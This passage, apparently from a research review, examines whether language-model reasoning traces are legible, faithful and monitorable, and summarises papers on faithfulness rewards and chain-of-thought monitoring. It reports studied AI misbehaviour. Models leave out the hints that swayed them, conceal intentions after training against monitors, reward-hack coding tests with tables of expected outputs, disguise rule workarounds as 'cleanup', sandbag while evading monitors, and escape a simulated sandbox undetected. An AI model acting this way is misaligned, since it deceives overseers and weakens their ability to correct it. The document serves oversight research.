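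There are several replies to this. Training on swapped traces shows what a network can learn when someone deliberately breaks the link between the trace and the problem, but nobody trains commercial models that way. When Valmeekam and colleagues left the link intact, 97.7% of the correct paths through mazes without loops came with a perfectly valid trace. They count anything short of 100% as a failure, but most overseers would be glad of that figure. (It was much lower on mazes harder than those in training, at about 52% for the hardest group.)

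There is also some direct evidence of the kind they ask for. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that most of one small model's stated steps corresponded to something it was computing, at least on one artificial task. Valmeekam and colleagues found similar results when they fine-tuned an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model on the mazes, so their finding isn't limited to networks that have never learned language. Whether a trace means what it appears to mean seems to depend on the training and the task, and a reader can't tell from the text.

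### Traces that a weaker model can finish

People's ratings and a model's accuracy after training indirectly measure how useful a trace is to a reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests this more directly by checking whether a weaker model can pick up a stronger model's reasoning partway through and finish the problem.

They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test. They cut off each correct trace after every third sentence and gave each resulting beginning to two weak models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. Their main score, transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy across all cut-off points.

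This invented example has five sentences and is cut off after each one. The problem is 98 × 102, which the weak model can't solve alone.

1. "Both numbers are 2 away from 100."
2. "So the product is 100² − 2²."
3. "100² is 10,000."
4. "2² is 4."
5. "10,000 − 4 is 9,996."

Suppose the weak model fails after the first sentence but succeeds from the second onwards. The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Suppose another trace has four sentences that only restate the question and point out that both numbers are even, followed by the answer, 9,996. The weak model succeeds only at the end, by copying the answer, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. Both traces are correct and easy to read, but only the first contains reasoning that someone else can use.

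| Model | Accuracy | Average trace, in tokens | Rank for transfer utility, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 960 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 686 | 7 |

Accuracy and transfer utility were negatively correlated (−0.39) across all models and tests. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that current training produces traces that work for strong models but are hard for weaker ones to use.

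The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it pools three different tests. Strong models were most accurate in mathematics, and weak models gained the least from the traces there, perhaps because the test offered no answer options to guess from. That difference between tests would be enough to produce a negative pooled correlation. When calculated for each test from the published scores, the correlation is about −0.25 in mathematics, −0.13 in science and −0.06 on the logic puzzles. With only 12 models, none of these can be distinguished from zero.

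Some of the most accurate models are clear exceptions and write reasoning that a much weaker model can build on. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for transfer utility. Kimi's rank owes a lot to stating its answer early, where the weak models could copy it. When the researchers removed every beginning that already contained the answer, Kimi fell from first to sixth in mathematics and from second to ninth in science. R1 stayed in the top three on every test.

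### Brevity, usefulness and reward models

Length predicts transfer utility better than accuracy does, with a correlation of +0.68. OpenReasoning's traces are more than eight times as long as Gemma's, and they helped the weak models much more. This conflicts with another common idea of legibility, that clear reasoning is short and doesn't repeat itself or backtrack. No model ranked in the top three on all four of brevity, lack of repetition, lack of backtracking and transfer utility.

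When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the ranking on the logic puzzles hardly changed, so length alone doesn't explain a high score there. In mathematics and science, though, the adjusted rankings only moderately resembled the originals, so length may account for much of the score.

The researchers also asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct. On mathematics problems that most of the strong models had failed, the larger of the two weak models caught 81% of R1's wrong solutions but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The strong models hadn't all failed the same problems, which could explain part of the difference. When another model inserted an error into correct traces for a shared set of problems, the rates were closer, at 83% and 77%. Transfer utility predicted the weak model's performance fairly well in mathematics, less well on the logic puzzles and not at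 all in science once the researchers allowed for length. A reader who doesn't know the relevant chemistry can't check a claim about it, even if the trace explains the reasoning in full.

This finding matters to anyone who plans to have cheap models check expensive ones. Training a model to keep its reasoning short, whether to save money or please users, may make its mistakes harder for a cheaper model to find. But Roytburg and colleagues only observed existing models, so they didn't show that training for transfer utility would make errors easier to catch.

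Reward models don't seem to encourage this kind of usefulness. The researchers scored traces with two general reward models and a step scorer. On problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, the scores had close to zero correlation with transfer utility (−0.08, −0.09 and −0.05).

One of the reward models did favour something else. Roytburg and colleagues have a second score for how evenly a trace spreads its useful information. They divide each trace into 50 equal parts and work out h, the share of traces in which a weak model first succeeds at each part:

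evenness = −Σ h log h ÷ log 50

The evenness score is 0 if success always comes at the same point and 1 if it is equally likely to come at any of the 50. On the same problems, scores from the reward model Skywork had a correlation of +0.44 with evenness. But evenness has a correlation of −0.91 with length, so Skywork may simply give higher scores to shorter traces. If so, training a model to score well on Skywork would push it away from the long traces that weak readers can use. This pattern was much weaker in the other general reward model, so it may not be typical.

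### Lessons from experts and from beginners

Research on teaching has found similar conflicts among human readers. Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, had experts and beginners explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements, and fewer concrete ones, than the beginners did. In an invented example, an expert says to "complete the path from the power source to the output", while a beginner says to clip the red wire to the fourth post.

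In a second experiment, novices tried to follow these instructions. Those taught by beginners did better on the circuit they had learned about, but those taught by experts did better on a different circuit. The idea of a path still applied to the new circuit, but details like the red wire and the fourth post did not.

Even for one group of readers, the better explanation depended on what they had to do next. Someone who tested the novices only on the first circuit would have concluded that experts explain badly. Asking whether a trace is easy to follow is much like that first test. An overseer may care more about the second test, because people often read a model's reasoning to predict what it will do on a different problem. The experiment concerned people learning to wire circuits, so it only suggests that the trace that is easiest to follow can differ from the one that best helps readers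 make such predictions.

The reader's prior knowledge also matters. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, Kalyuga describes how support that helps beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, once they know more. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of a paper he wrote with Sweller, Ayres and Chandler, reports this pattern for most of the teaching techniques the paper reviews.

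The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. Suppose a textbook multiplies out (100 − 2)(100 + 2) as 10,000 + 200 − 200 − 4 before giving 9,996. A beginner needs the middle terms to see why the shortcut works. A reader who already recognises the difference of two squares as a single unit has to use some of their working memory to read the extra terms, match them to what they know and confirm that they add nothing new.

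The effect has held up in later research. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod of 60 studies with almost 6,000 people. It found that beginners learned more with more help, while knowledgeable learners learned more with less help.

These studies measured learning, whereas an overseer has to check reasoning for errors. Detail that bores a skilled learner might still help a skilled checker find an error, particularly at a step where the usual pattern doesn't apply. The effect is a good reason to doubt that more detail is always clearer, but it doesn't show how much detail a specialist needs to catch a mistake.

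### Legible to whom

The legibility of a trace therefore depends on who reads it, so any single legibility score assumes a particular reader. R1 shows how much the choice of reader can matter. DeepSeek-AI edited R1's training traces so that users would find them natural. Laypeople then rated R1's traces the least clear of four kinds, but small models usually learned best from them, and weak models could finish problems from them more easily than from the traces of nine of the 11 other models. The two groups of researchers may have used different versions of R1. These results don't contradict each other, because each concerns a different reader with a different task.

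A developer who rewards legibility has to choose one of these readers, knowingly or not. A reward based on the lay ratings would favour something like the 40-word algorithmic traces, even though they leave out most of the reasoning. A reward based on weak models' success would probably favour traces thousands of tokens long, which a busy person wouldn't finish. A reward based on specialists' preferences might favour the compressed steps that the geometry experts used, which a beginner couldn't follow. Kirchner and colleagues' legibility tax is likewise the accuracy lost in satisfying one small verifier, and the loss could be larger or smaller with a different one.

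Bhambri and colleagues suggest leaving the trace to serve the model and writing a separate explanation for the user. This is appealing because people rated the team's summaries of R1 traces more than a point higher than the traces themselves. A developer could also write different explanations for laypeople, specialists and automated checkers without changing the reasoning that produced the answer. But the people who rated the summaries never saw the original traces, so they couldn't have noticed if a summary had left out the doubt or guess that mattered most.

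## Rewarding a model for faithful reasoning

Rewarding reasoning traces because they suit a reader favours those traces whether or not they are true. A developer could try to reward faithfulness instead, but nobody can measure it directly. The developer therefore has to reward the result of a test, and a model may learn to pass the test without becoming more faithful.

### How researchers test a trace

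One test of faithfulness is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 openly released models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1. The rates also depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three automatic classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

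Another test is to alter the trace, as Jia and Mu did by inserting mistakes. Researchers also cut traces short or replace them with filler such as rows of dots. If the answer depended on the trace, it should then change. Paraphrasing a trace keeps its meaning, so the answer should stay the same.

Tutek and colleagues introduced the unlearning test in 2025. Researchers train the model until it has lost the knowledge in one step of a trace, then ask the question again without letting it write a trace. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that knowledge.

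### One trace that passes and fails

Suppose a user asks a model to pick a good way to improve their health from options that include a spa trip and restaurant food. The model chooses the spa trip. When the user adds "I think it's restaurant food", the model switches and writes that restaurants serve varied meals, that varied meals supply more nutrients, and that restaurant food is therefore the best choice.

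This trace fails the hint test because it never mentions the user's opinion. A researcher then changes the second step to say that restaurant meals contain a lot of salt, and the model changes its answer back to the spa trip. The trace passes this test because the answer depended on that step. In a third test, the researcher removes the model's knowledge that varied meals supply more nutrients and asks again, with the hint but without a trace. The trace fails this test because the model still answers "restaurant food", as the user suggested.

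The results are compatible. The hint led the model to write an argument, and the argument led it to the answer, but the trace didn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the unlearning test to traces that had failed the hint test, and argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be a fair definition of faithfulness, but someone who wants to know whether a model flatters its users needs the trace to mention the hint.

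The multiplication example from the opening section shows what a reward for passing such tests might do. Method C silently used the shortcut for 98 × 102 and then wrote out long multiplication. If a researcher altered a digit in the working, C would usually still answer 9,996, and so fail the test. Training could fix this by getting the model to write "10,000 − 4", which is method A. This would change only the text, making it true without reducing accuracy. Training could instead get the model to actually use long multiplication, which is method B, but the model would lose some accuracy. Or the model could keep finding the answer by the shortcut, write out the same false working, and learn to copy its final answer from the last line. The altered digit would then carry through to the answer, and the model would pass with a trace as misleading as before.

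### Training for right answers

Before rewarding faithfulness, a developer might ask whether ordinary outcome rewards reduce it. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used a language model to help write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They placed the argument at the start of the reasoning of the model being tested, had that model continue, and compared the result with its normal response. They counted the model as faithful if both responses were consistent from start to finish, with any change of position explained, and if the planted argument had changed either its answer or the conclusion of its reasoning.

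Twelve open models failed this test about half the time. For two families of models, Han and colleagues could compare versions from different stages of training:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitation | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | Not tested |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the faithfulness score by 10 to 14 points, but reinforcement learning straight from the base model made almost no difference. Outcome rewards can therefore reduce faithfulness on this measure, but they don't always. Han and colleagues suggest that the usual rewards depend on whether the answer is right and in the right format, not on whether the reasoning supports it. They also applied a published reward for step-by-step reasoning to responses from four R1 models.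 Inconsistent responses averaged 0.67 and consistent ones 0.63, so using that reward would not have favoured consistency.

The test questionably counts a model as unfaithful if it spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, on the grounds that the argument didn't change its answer. Reinforcement learning often makes models better at catching errors, which could account for some of the drop. But across the 12 models, most failures came from inconsistency, which an overseer has good reason to care about. These failures include cases where a model went back to the right answer without saying why.

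Silent corrections may also explain why the models scored only 24% on code and 28% on mathematics but 70% on legal questions. A model has to repair a wrong step in a calculation before it can finish, whereas a legal argument can proceed in more than one way. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found nearly the reverse, with traces in logic and mathematics more likely to be faithful than those on factual questions, so rankings like these depend on the test.

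### Traces that other models can follow

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward a model when other models can follow its trace to the same answer. They call the method REMUL:

1. A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer.
2. Software cuts the trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines.
3. Three "listener" models continue from each cut-off point to an answer of their own.
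4. The speaker gets a point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, even if its own is wrong.
5. In a separate stage, the researchers fine-tune the speaker on correct answers, without scoring the trace.

They trained two models of about 14 billion parameters on 1,250 reasoning questions, then tested them on four other sets. These are the averages for Qwen3-14B. The last column runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when inserted mistakes affect the answer more.

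| Training | Accuracy | Credits the hint that changed its answer | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.70 |
| Reward for right answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.68 |
| Reward for matching listeners | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.74 |
| Both in a single reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.70 |
| Reward for crediting hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.67 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.73 |

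Rewarding the model for crediting hints worked very well on the hint test but not on any other measure. Accuracy fell by nearly five points, and the answers became less sensitive to mistakes in the trace, so the reward seems to have changed only the text of the trace.

The reward for matching listeners improved both faithfulness scores, although it didn't target either directly. Used alone, it lowered accuracy by about three points. When accuracy was added to the same reward, the two goals interfered, and the model did worse than the original on both accuracy and hints. REMUL's separate fine-tuning stage recovered the accuracy and kept more than half of the improvement in each faithfulness score. But the gains are small. One of the four test sets had only 120 questions, so the two-point rise in accuracy there amounts to two or three questions.

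The reward also doesn't distinguish method B from method C. A listener who reads the first half of a correct long multiplication will reach 9,996 whether or not the speaker used that method. The reward measures how legible the reasoning is to models of similar ability, much as Roytburg and colleagues' transfer utility does.

REMUL's traces were also simpler. Phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" fell from an average of 4.2 per trace to 3.8, and traces got shorter on three of the four test sets. A language model grading legibility rated them above the original model's. Sivakumaran and colleagues regard these changes as a benefit, but they could also help explain the results. A model that seldom reconsiders will miss most mistakes inserted into its trace, so it will look more faithful on that test even if the trace describes its reasoning no better. Losing useful checks could also explain why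 the listener reward reduced accuracy on its own. Part of the gain may therefore come from tidier, more linear reasoning, which a reward for evaluators' taste might also have produced. The increase in credited hints is harder to explain this way.

### Does one kind of faithfulness bring the others?

The model that learned to credit hints shows why a developer should run tests other than the one used in training. Sun, Wang and colleagues did this systematically in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (May 2026). They had three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters write several traces for each multiple-choice question and scored the traces on one test. They then trained each model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and ran the other tests on the trained models.

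Training for the unlearning test improved scores on other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training for one of the tests that alter the trace improved scores on another test of that kind in only 96 of 144, when chance alone would give about half. Training models to react to inserted mistakes made them worse on the paraphrase test in 8 of 12 cases, presumably because they became more sensitive to any change in the text, even a harmless one.

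The gains were tiny, averaging 0.02 with the preference method on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. But they didn't come with a loss of accuracy, which rose by 6 to 8 points on science questions and hardly changed on logic questions.

The question about the spa trip comes from this study. Before training, one model chose the spa trip but wrote that its main benefit was "often aesthetic services or stress reduction", which might not improve health. After training, it chose the same answer and explained that rest is good for you. Sun and colleagues think that most of the gains shared by several tests came from traces that agreed better with their answers. Readers benefit from that agreement, but a grader who just liked coherent reasoning would have rewarded it too. Brevity can't explain the gains, because the length of the traces barely changed.

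The unlearning test seems the best target of the group, since a model can't easily pass it through wording alone. In principle it would expose method C, because a model that had forgotten long multiplication could still use the shortcut. But Sun and colleagues avoid using it on mathematics or code, because numbers and operators appear everywhere and making a model forget one disrupts its work on unrelated problems. The test also can't reveal an influence that the trace never mentions.

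### A reward that paid for needing any text at all

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a model for depending on its trace and found no measurable improvement. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. The reward was:

reward = correctness × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Correctness is 1 if the model's decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Dependence is 1 if cutting the reasoning trace off partway changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. A right decision earns 1.3 if the model needed the rest of its reasoning to reach it, and 1 if it didn't.

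Cutting the trace removed reasoning, but it also made the model more likely to speak, whatever the missing part would have contained. With its reasoning mode off, this model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Mendi and Bent showed the effect of interruption by replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, which changed 40.3% of decisions. Keeping the first half of the real trace changed only 27.7%, and they attribute the difference of 12.6 percentage points to the trace's content. The reward didn't separate the two effects, so a model could earn it by depending on having some text in the usual place, regardless of what that text was.

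Training did not increase the part that depends on content:

| Reward | Effect of content in three training runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 12.6 |
| Right decisions only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Right decisions and dependence | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

Results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards. It therefore takes several runs to show that a gain of two or three points from a faithfulness reward isn't luck.

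Decisions didn't improve either. One possible cause is that the training compares attempts at the same problem with each other. If they all get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them, even when they are all wrong. This happened in about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts. Mendi and Bent cut that to about 3 in 16 by making the attempts more varied, but performance levelled off at the same point, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation.

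After training with the dependence reward, the model's stated reason for speaking was of the expected kind in 47.4% of cases, up from 37.8%. Its decisions were no better, so the training seems to have improved only its explanations of the same behaviour. Even that improvement is uncertain, because two people who sorted a sample of these reasons into categories agreed on only 38.3% of them.

### Making the answer go through the trace

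Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, left the reward alone and changed how training adjusts the model. They want information from the question, P, to reach the answer, A, by way of the trace, C. A faithful trace should meet three conditions:

Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who has read the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer.

A reasoning trace is complete when I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that for someone who has read the trace C, the question P adds almost no information about the answer A.

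Necessity: changing C changes A.

Each condition rules out a particular failure. A vague trace isn't sufficient. The trace in favour of restaurant food isn't complete, because it omits the user's hint, which affected the answer. An explanation that the model writes after settling on an answer isn't necessary for reaching that answer.

Jia and colleagues tried four methods. Normally, every token in an attempt contributes to the adjustment, but the most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the tokens of the trace contribute directly. The other three weaken the direct link between question and answer, for example by hiding the question from the answer while the software computes the adjustment.

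In their first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on arithmetic problems that came with a guess from "a Stanford professor". The guess was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the guess, usually without mentioning it. All four methods made it mention the guess more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong. To test whether more than the wording had changed, the researchers altered the guess in either the question or the trace and measured how much the answer shifted. After ordinary training, altering the question had the larger effect. With three of the four methods, altering the trace had at least as large an effect as altering the question, which is good evidence that training had changed how the model reached its answers.

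In the second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned the reward by passing visible tests. With every training method, they learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, and success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, the reasoning traces contained only general remarks about debugging. With CoT Gradient, they usually contained the table, so a reader could see the cheating. The pattern was the same for models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

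The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to hints when a model has trained without them. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics, then gave it wrong hints. On problems without hints, the model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate as the one trained the ordinary way, and wrong hints misled it just as easily. But when it followed a wrong hint, about 90% of its traces reflected the hint, whereas under ordinary training, traces reflected the hint less often as training continued.

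Among these experiments, this is the strongest evidence that training can make traces more faithful without reducing accuracy. The shortcuts were crude, though, and a subtler influence might be harder to recognise in a trace than a copied guess or a table of outputs. Jia and colleagues' measures also need careful interpretation, because one of them ranked two models in the wrong order when the researchers checked it against how often each model's traces mentioned using a hint.

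### Steps that the evidence supports

Some researchers use "faithful" to mean that the documents a model was given support what it writes. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions that require several documents, with a second model checking whether each step uses the necessary evidence. Training reinforces only the supported steps in attempts that score above average, and penalizes only the unsupported steps in attempts that score below average. A model gets a higher reward for saying that it doesn't know than for giving a wrong answer.

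Training with FaithRL raised the share of supported steps from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary outcome rewards produced no meaningful increase. A Llama model trained with FaithRL reached 84.3% accuracy with 9.8% wrong answers, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% under outcome rewards. A Qwen model was about as accurate with either method but gave half as many wrong answers with FaithRL. *GRACE* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only right answers lowered the model's step score from 67.7 to 63.6, and adding a reward for supported steps improved both accuracy and the step score.

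These gains are useful, but they come from a form of process supervision, so a step that the documents fully support may still have played no part in producing the answer.

### Tasks that need the trace

Jia and Mu found that traces matter more on harder tasks, and the original Qwen3-14B shows a similar pattern in the REMUL experiments. It scored 0.58 and 0.52 out of 1 for needing most of its trace on the two test sets where it was right about a third of the time, compared with 0.33 and 0.28 on the two where it was right at least 65% of the time. The four test sets differ in many ways, so these results can't establish the cause. Sensitivity to inserted mistakes also did not follow the same order.

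On an easy task, asking for more explanation can produce more text without making much more of the reasoning necessary. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether short passages were positive or negative. Telling the model to explain why each step was necessary increased the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of steps that were necessary rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Telling it instead to go through the key words one at a time raised that share from 11.9% to 20.6%, but cut accuracy from 95% to 76%. The model's answers depended more on its written steps, but it was using a worse method, as in method B.

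*FaithCoT-Bench* found many unfaithful traces on very hard problems as well as trivial ones. On trivial problems, models tended to justify an answer they already had. On very hard ones, they skipped steps or contradicted themselves. Traces may be most reliable on problems that a model can solve only by working through them.

Training can move a problem out of that range. Mendi and Bent tried to predict Qwen3-8B's decisions from its internal activity, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before the model reasoned, the score was 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 they got from the words of the conversation alone. By the end of the reasoning trace it was 0.98, so the model seems to have reached its decision while writing. They then fine-tuned the same model on decisions alone. It made better decisions without a trace than the original had made with one, and they could predict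 its decisions before it wrote anything, with a score of 0.997. When they turned its reasoning back on, its decisions became worse than the original's.

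## Leaving reasoning ungraded so that it can be monitored

A model can learn to pass a test of faithfulness without writing more faithful traces, so some developers try not to grade traces at all. They still read the traces, or have another model read them, to check whether a model is cheating on a task or planning something it shouldn't. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to keep strong training pressure off its models' traces and uses the traces to catch cheating and other misbehaviour, including by agents it runs internally.

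If a developer marks a trace down whenever the model admits to guessing, the model can recover the lost reward by guessing less or by admitting it less, and a grader who sees only the text can't tell which has happened. OpenAI showed in 2025 that training models against a monitor of their traces can lead them to conceal bad intentions. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) starts from this result. Rewarding the reasoning that evaluators prefer has a milder aim but could have a similar effect, because a grader who likes orderly, confident reasoning will tend to mark down doubts, guesses and abandoned ideas, which are often what an overseer most wants to see.

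OpenAI also argues that leaving traces ungraded has a benefit. An outcome reward reinforces whatever text helps the model reach a good answer, so an ungraded trace should contain the thinking the model needs. This is plausible, but the maze experiments showed that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group of about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, make the general case for keeping reasoning monitorable. They call readable traces a new but fragile opportunity for safety. They accept that monitors of traces will miss some misbehaviour, and they ask developers to consider how each training decision might affect what a trace reveals.

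### Scoring what a monitor can learn

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability. In each one, a second model reads what the first model produced and tries to predict something about its behaviour. The evaluations are of three kinds:

- Intervention: researchers change the question, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect that the change affected the answer.
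- Process: only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor has to say which one the model used.
- Outcome property: the model has done something that researchers can verify separately, such as cheating on a programming task, and the monitor has to detect it.

The main score multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

score = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of innocent cases it clears

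If a monitor flags 8 of 10 cheating attempts and clears 81 of 90 honest ones, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would catch all the cheating but score 0, because it would clear no honest attempts.

Monitorability is a different target from faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves out "2 × 2 = 4" while doing long multiplication. The trace is not a complete record of the computation, but a monitor that can do that sum can still follow it. By this standard, the geometry expert's failure to mention that BD = BD does no harm, as long as the reader can see it too. Leaving out steps that only the expert could supply would still be a problem.

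In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, especially when it could read the trace. Most leading models scored well, although monitors did badly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

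OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint. This made monitoring more accurate, but the improvement was smaller when the monitor could read only the model's reply and not the new reasoning trace before it. The reasoning evidently revealed more than the replies did, which is a good reason to treat the two differently.

OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first and then changed little. Two runs from one company can't rule out that longer training or different rewards would reduce monitorability, but they count against the idea that outcome rewards always make reasoning traces less informative.

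### A drop caused by noise

In one of the 2025 results, monitorability on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to a flaw in the measurement.

An intervention test compares how often a model behaves in a certain way with and without the change to the question:

effect = rate with the change − rate without it

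OpenAI sampled 30 answers under each condition and kept every problem where the measured effect was above zero. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 12 times out of 30 without a hint and 14 times out of 30 with one. The measured effect is about 0.07, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. If the hint did nothing, an accurate trace would show no influence from it, yet the monitor's score would still drop for not finding any.

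The new method uses a random 60% of the answers to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible, and the other 40% to calculate the score. Using the same answers for both would favour problems where luck had exaggerated the effect. With this correction, too few problems remained late in training to support any score. So the apparent drop wasn't evidence that training had damaged the traces, though the correction doesn't show that they stayed informative on that test either.

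### The monitorability tax

A bigger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may be able to do more of its thinking without writing it down. To see how this affects monitoring, OpenAI did the initial training of a family of models using amounts of computing power that varied a hundredfold. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning and tested each at several levels of reasoning effort.

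A large model that reasons briefly and a small model that reasons at length can be about equally good at a task, but the small model's longer trace generally makes it easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the small model pays for more computation and may have to accept slightly lower accuracy. OpenAI calls these drawbacks the monitorability tax.

This tax comes from using a small model that needs to write more down, whereas the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured comes from training a model to write for a reader. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. OpenAI also didn't count the time users spend waiting, which matters when a model writes thousands of extra tokens.

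### Less to read in 2026

More recent evidence is less reassuring than the results of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, at most trace lengths, monitors get less information from Astra's traces than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the difference arises because Astra's traces are shorter. They often omit the evidence a monitor needs, and more of them are empty or nearly so. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, but it remained on two others. One of these used health questions that included a patient's own opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of it, much like those in the earlier trace that argued for restaurant food. However, Astra credited the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did.

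Wording also played a small part. When Astra got around the rules of an impossible programming task, it often described the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a grader who preferred professional-sounding reasoning would have chosen Astra's version.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace. OpenAI tests this by giving a model an instruction about its trace, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their traces even when told they were being monitored.

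OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside text about something else. In a staged sabotage test, a monitor that read both the reasoning trace and the actions caught almost all of the sabotage. But when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and avoid detection, its monitors usually failed to notice, and the company thinks it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably.

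OpenAI's policy of avoiding strong direct pressure on traces therefore wasn't enough to keep them informative. Even an ungraded trace shows an overseer only the reasoning that the model writes down, and the system card suggests that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and is less inclined to. AISI's tests of mathematics without written working also suggest this.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. Monitoring actions instead of reasoning would not fully make up for this. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI ran a simulated test in which it asked models to break out of a restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts made by a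 version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That version refused to try in 64% of runs. Tomek Korbak, first author on the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring traces "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

### Traces that stop making sense

An overseer can also learn little from a long trace if they can't understand it. Outcome rewards don't penalize a model for using words in ways that nobody else would, so ungraded traces may drift from ordinary language.

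Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied the reasoning traces of 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote passages that mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and characters from other scripts, then returned to coherent prose for the final answer. Claude models' traces were more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces. Illegible passages became more common as questions got harder.

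Jose then cut traces off where their legibility fell below a threshold and made the model answer from the readable part. Accuracy fell by 53%, which implies that the model was using the text after the cutoff, so an overseer cannot safely ignore the unreadable parts.

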